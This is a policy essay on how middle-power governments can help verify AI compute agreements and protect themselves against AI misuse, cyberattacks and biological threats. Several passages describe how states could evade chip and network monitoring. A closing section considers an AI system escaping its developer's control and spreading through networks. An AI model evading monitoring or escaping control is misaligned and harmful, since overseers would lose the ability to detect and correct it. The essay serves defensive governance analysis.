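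A site at the lower end of that range could still matter. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that rate would reach 10^25 operations in a month and 10^26 in less than ten months. The four proposed agreements that ban large training runs set limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. As training methods improve, training a dangerous model will take less compute, so the limit will have to fall and hidden sites will become harder to find. Governments might then have to restrict research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects.

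### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could visit data centres without new technology, though no AI treaty yet gives them the right to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors can count machines, install cameras and seals, and confirm that a switched-off building stays off. But they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so a host could run forbidden work during a visit or wait until the inspectors had left.

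Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which program they ran. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break it. A government could tamper with the chips, or the supplier could have built in a secret weakness. China has particular reason to worry about a built-in weakness, since the best chips are designed in America.

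Network taps avoid part of this problem because they are separate from the chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. A tap on the cables between them records this traffic, and a computer that both sides trust compares it with the traffic the declared work should produce. This could show whether chips that supposedly only answer users' questions are training a model. The chips' owner might evade detection by routing data around the tap or disguising one kind of computation as another.

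Taps are still prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which combines taps with re-computation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the developers themselves, and Amodo's single rack is a very small part of a frontier data centre.

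Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which fixes its contents without revealing them. The inspectors later choose some intervals at random, re-run them on trusted machines and check that the results match. If 5% of the intervals were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

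1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. A cheat could try to hide within that tolerance. A developer could also design code or data that passes the check while serving another purpose.

Even a perfect match would not show that the developer did nothing else with its chips, so inspectors would need power meters or other sensors to estimate the total amount of computing. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips could be off by 10%, the developer could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 chips, as many as the hidden site in the earlier example.

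Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade most of these technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Combining methods helps because a cheating state would have to evade all of them at once.

None of this shows that a model is safe. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on every side accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can yet detect whether an AI system will cause harm. An agreement that depended on tests for dangerous capabilities would need tests that every side accepts, as well as honest reports of what ran.

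### Tasks that suit a follower

A follower does not need a frontier model for most of this work. The table covers what governments could do, though companies could do some of it too.

| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Build open prototypes | Hardware engineers, a few racks of chips, and independent attackers who may publish what they find |
| Host trials | A data centre whose owner will admit foreign experts, and written rules on what they may see |
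| Train inspectors | A mock data centre, and trainees from both leaders' countries |
| Supply neutral hardware | A factory that both leaders can inspect, and spare devices that either can take apart |
| Run a neutral data centre | A site both leaders accept, very strong security, and guards from both sides |

Open prototypes and small trials are the easiest place to begin. Teams could practise on open-weight models, as the seismologists did on earthquakes, because they can re-run the models' training or monitor their traffic without exposing anyone's secrets. A follower company could lend part of a data centre for a trial more easily than a leader could, since it has fewer secrets that the leaders would want.

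Training inspectors takes longer but costs little. The UK-Norway partners ran six exercises for students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for methods that AI inspectors could borrow from the UN's nuclear agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests trial inspections of data centres before a permanent agency takes over.

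Neutral hardware is harder to provide. A country with a good electronics industry could make taps or sensors, but each leader would have to be sure that the other had not compromised the factory. One remedy is to let each leader choose devices at random and keep some to take apart. The designs should be public, and the parts should be simple enough to examine.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes the neutral data centre. A country being checked would run its work at home on hardware that produces digital fingerprints of the data. It would then bring the data to the neutral site, where the fingerprints would show that nothing had changed. The other country's tests would run there, and both countries would see only the result. The tests could also be kept secret so that the country being checked could not prepare a model just to pass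 them. UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have already demonstrated a simpler kind of private checking with existing technology.

Britain is an obvious candidate for several of these tasks. tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's early investment in UK AISI brought it influence and talent, and that verification offers a similar chance. Few governments have prepared for verification in law. Schwab and colleagues found no provision in the twenty jurisdictions they studied for an international body that could audit developers and certify that they comply.

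### Would the leaders accept them?

China may see many middle powers more as American allies than as inspectors. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Britain has a new defence partnership with the United States. Even Sweden, which belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact in 1976, joined NATO in 2024.

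The seismic work suggests that an ally can still be useful. Norway was a NATO member, and the United States had paid for its array. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes that comparison with American and Soviet records after the Cold War showed the array had detected all the tests. The Soviet Union did not have to rely on Norway's honesty, because in the trials Moscow had its own centre to analyse the shared data. Allies can probably help most with instruments and data that both leaders can check. The leaders are less likely to accept an ally as the judge of an ambiguous case, and might prefer a mixed team that includes inspectors from both countries and from one that works well with each, such as Singapore.

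The leaders may also decide they don't need anyone else. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could cooperate directly. If the leaders work directly with each other, followers might supply useful designs but have no say in what the agreement covers.

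It is also quite possible that the leaders will never reach an agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for almost twenty years before governments were ready to negotiate, and the treaty is still not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. There may be less time to prepare for an AI agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps. Harack thinks a fairly complete system for AI would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If work starts only after a crisis has made the leaders willing to sign, the tools probably won't be ready in time.

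Some of the tools would be useful without a treaty. Location checks could help enforce export controls, and private checking could let a hospital confirm which model a supplier is really running. These tools could also help a government spy on other countries' computing or shut it down, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A neutral data centre would be of little use without an agreement, so a follower could design one now and wait to build it until both leaders had agreed to use it.

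## How can a follower protect itself from systems it does not control?

A government with no influence over any AI developer can still prepare for an epidemic and make its hospitals harder to hack. These protections work whichever company built the attacker's model, and even if the attacker uses no AI. The country also keeps most of the benefit, because backups in its hospitals mainly protect its own patients.

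The harm from misuse depends on three things:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures in much the same way. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts to cause harm, defence makes them less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage. Against attacks on a power grid, for example, governments can prosecute attackers across borders (avoidance), find and repair flaws in the software (defence), and give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid (remedies).

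Suppose a country's organisations face 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs €1 million. The yearly damage is €10 million. If AI agents make attacks five times as common, the damage rises to €50 million. But if the country then halves the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success, the damage falls to €6.25 million, less than before AI agents were used.

### The adaptation buffer

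The adaptation buffer is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The term comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She was replying to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely.

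Toner thinks this would fail because a capability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it. A rule about the most capable systems only has to cover a few huge computing clusters, but a rule meant to stop anyone from getting AI that can help a novice hack a power grid has to cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually people with a good gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though uranium enrichment gave inspectors something physical to control.

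Toner would use the buffer to build defences, and she suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can forecast it earlier. Most followers can do little to delay a release, but any government can act on forecasts that others publish.

Bernardi and colleagues had already described what a society should do with such warnings. It should identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work, then repeat the cycle. In 2024, their example of AI-assisted cyberattacks was largely a forecast. Anthropic has since tried their recommendation of staged release with Mythos Preview, and UK AISI has begun to measure how long hacking skills take to reach open-weight models. Risk assessment has therefore improved a great deal, but putting responses into practice is still slow.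 Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood the harm.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security teams originally used this software to test their own defences. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

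The NCSC published no count of the attacks. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate, or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though nobody has established how many.

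The agents search more thoroughly than human attackers and learn immediately from a failed attempt. However, the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Typical failures were a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two systems, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents' activity is also conspicuous, so ordinary monitoring can detect it, at least until somebody designs stealthier agents.

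This finding has limits, because the NCSC's job is to promote good practice and it sees only the attacks that somebody has noticed. Still, it fits earlier experience. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the program exploited.

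Official warnings can also arrive late. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that on 3 November, when the NCSC's head predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. By then, a wave of serious flaws had become known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) notes that emergency responders were strained but takes the extra work on repairs as a sign that the system is coping.

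### What a government can finish in time

One recent capability took about five months to spread:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 |
| October | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the weights |
| November | Moonshot AI publishes the weights |
| 8 December | UK AISI reports that the two models perform comparably on three new simulated networks |

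The dates come from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and are consistent with the institute's earlier estimate of four to seven months. A government that waited for proof that open models had caught up would have had no buffer, because the weights were already public when the result appeared.

The next buffer, the time before open-weight models match a new frontier ability, has already begun. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. UK AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models again take five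 to seven months to catch up, they will have this ability between February and April 2027. A government that first heard of it on 1 December would have two to four months left. Past lags are an uncertain guide to a jump this large, so the estimate is useful for planning but may be too early or too late.

Here is a rough guide to what fits into that time:

| Time available | Work a government can finish |
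|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Take unnecessary systems off the internet, turn on automatic updates and two-step login, and warn hospitals and utilities |
| Two to five months | Practise restoring services from offline backups, separate medical equipment from office networks, and hire emergency responders |
| Several years | Replace old control systems in power and water plants, train specialists, and pass and enforce new security laws |

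The slowest defensive work has to start before a model that can attack the systems appears. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. If a water company waits until an open-weight model can attack its control systems before it starts replacing them, they will remain vulnerable for years.

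Installing security fixes quickly may not be enough. The NCSC now wants organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But in October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a fix before the update is released. The attacks worked after a single click and cost about $1,000 each. Because attacks can arrive before the update does, a government also needs to limit what an attacker can reach from one infected computer.

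### Do defenders need frontier models?

A leading model can search a hospital's software for flaws before criminals find them, so a country without frontier models may seem bound to fall behind attackers. In spring 2026, only twelve partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and about forty other organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The US government and UK AISI also had access. Chatham House warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity.

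The autumn attacks weaken this objection. The attackers mostly used models that anyone can download or rent, so defenders could use them too, as Hugging Face did. Countries without access also receive the fixes for flaws that others find. In October alone, developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Those fixes are as available to a ministry in Ghana as to a bank in New York, but the ministry has to install them.

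Having the best model does not solve the defender's problem either. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target system, whereas a hospital can't let an agent experiment on equipment that patients depend on. An NCSC technology chief expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

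The objection is stronger when the attacker is a hostile state with a frontier model, or when the target is software that only one country uses. Frontier labs in California will not look for flaws in Kenya's tax system, for example, unless Kenya asks. Zero Energy also suggests that ordinary good security practice will stop fewer attacks once models of that strength are freely available. A country should therefore seek frontier access for a small team that examines its most important national systems, but most of its organisations will gain more from good security practice than from frontier access.

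### Biological threats

The buffer for biology may already have run out. Toner thought it began in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices real help with known biological threats. Open-weight models have since overtaken that system in general capability, though general capability is an imperfect guide to skill in biology.

Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests several defences, including screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make the DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A country without such companies can require its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen. This makes an attack at home harder, but an attacker abroad can still use a careless supplier and start an epidemic that crosses the border.

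Early detection and stockpiles help wherever an outbreak starts. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected twelve days earlier has infected only an eighth as many people. Hospitals can report unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can test wastewater for known diseases and, with more expensive equipment, for unfamiliar ones.

Protective equipment also works against a disease that nobody has seen before, while a vaccine takes months at best. A reusable respirator for each of 500,000 nurses, drivers, power workers and others whose work must continue would cost €15 million at €30 each, plus storage and spare filters. That is about a fifth of what UK AISI spends in a year, and the respirators would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

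### Reporting incidents

Japan could detect the autumn rise because organisations there must report serious data breaches to the regulator. Few countries have anything similar for AI failures. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments create reporting systems and protect whistleblowers, and that nonprofits run pilots.

Pooling reports from many places helps reveal faults that are rare in any one of them. If a fault in a medical AI system has a 2% chance of appearing at a given hospital each month, a single hospital would take about four years on average to see it. A register covering 100 hospitals would receive two reports on average in the first month. Small countries have fewer hospitals, so they gain the most from a shared register.

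The register also has to record AI's part in an incident, which is often hard to determine. A bank may know that somebody stole its data but not whether an AI agent did it. A government can start by adding a few questions to its existing forms for data breaches and medical errors: which model and version was in use, what the model could access, and what it did. Reports of near misses are useful too, but people will submit them only if they don't expect punishment.

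### Foreign models in public services

A ministry that uses a foreign model can limit the damage from a fault even if it cannot examine the model. It might set these conditions:

- The model can reach only the records and tools that its task requires.
- An official approves any action that is hard to reverse, such as stopping a benefit or opening a dam.
- The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, so that the ministry can repeat its tests.
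- The ministry keeps its own logs, instructions and test cases in a form that another supplier can use.
- A second supplier's model has passed the same tests, and staff can work without AI for several days.

The first two conditions also address the slower danger of officials handing more and more decisions to the model because it usually does well. Bernardi and colleagues suggest restricting automation in high-stakes work until a system has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines.

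The last two make it possible to switch suppliers, which foreign users of Fable 5 had to do without warning in June 2026. Switching software is fairly easy, but checking that the new model does the job is harder. Suppose a benefits office keeps 300 past cases with known correct answers. If a replacement model makes no serious mistakes on them, its true rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1% rate would still mean 1,000 serious mistakes a year in an office that decides 100,000 cases, so officials would need to keep checking the model's decisions.

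A benefits office can wait a few months before adopting a new model, but a security team should try one as soon as it can, because attackers will have something similar before long.

### What small budgets allow

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements. All thirteen national strategies heavily emphasize development, but the paper rates attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. Governments that discussed risks focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

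The ratings are based on what governments wrote, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that states often promise more in their strategies than they can deliver. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Most African countries have no AI strategy at all.

Iluobe and Selvan argue that many of AI's harms are already present, in response to the view that safety is a luxury for governments that still lack clinics and electricity. They also want African governments to pay more attention to long-term dangers, such as dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power. A government with little money can reasonably begin with the near-term harms, because it can reduce those by itself, while the long-term ones need international agreement.

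Much of the necessary work requires more attention than money. Security agencies publish their advice for free, and automatic updates, two-step login and offline backups are cheap. A country where most people pay by phone through one or two companies could protect those companies first. It could also add the AI questions to its breach forms and borrow another country's contract terms for buying models.

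Neighbouring countries can share the cost of protection that is too expensive for one country alone. Chatham House recommends that middle powers exchange information about threats and support cross-border response teams, and poorer countries could do the same. If a team of 30 specialists cost €1.5 million a year, six countries could share it for €250,000 each, provided they did not all need it at once. Local testing also matters, because research cited by Iluobe and Selvan shows that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

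### Loss of control at a leader

None of these measures helps much if a leader loses control of its own system. Toner says her argument covers misuse, not AI takeover. The buffer exists because criminals get a capability months after the leader does. A system that escaped the leader's control would have the capability from the start, so there may be no time between the first warning and the harm.

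The system might also be one that a company uses only internally. According to an analysis in Lawfare, such models may pose some of the most serious future risks, and rules on public release don't cover them. A follower's procurement contracts have no effect on them either. Strong network security might slow an escaped system that tried to spread through a country's computers, and emergency stocks could keep hospitals open for a while. But a country cannot count on its own defences against a system far more capable than any it can test them with.
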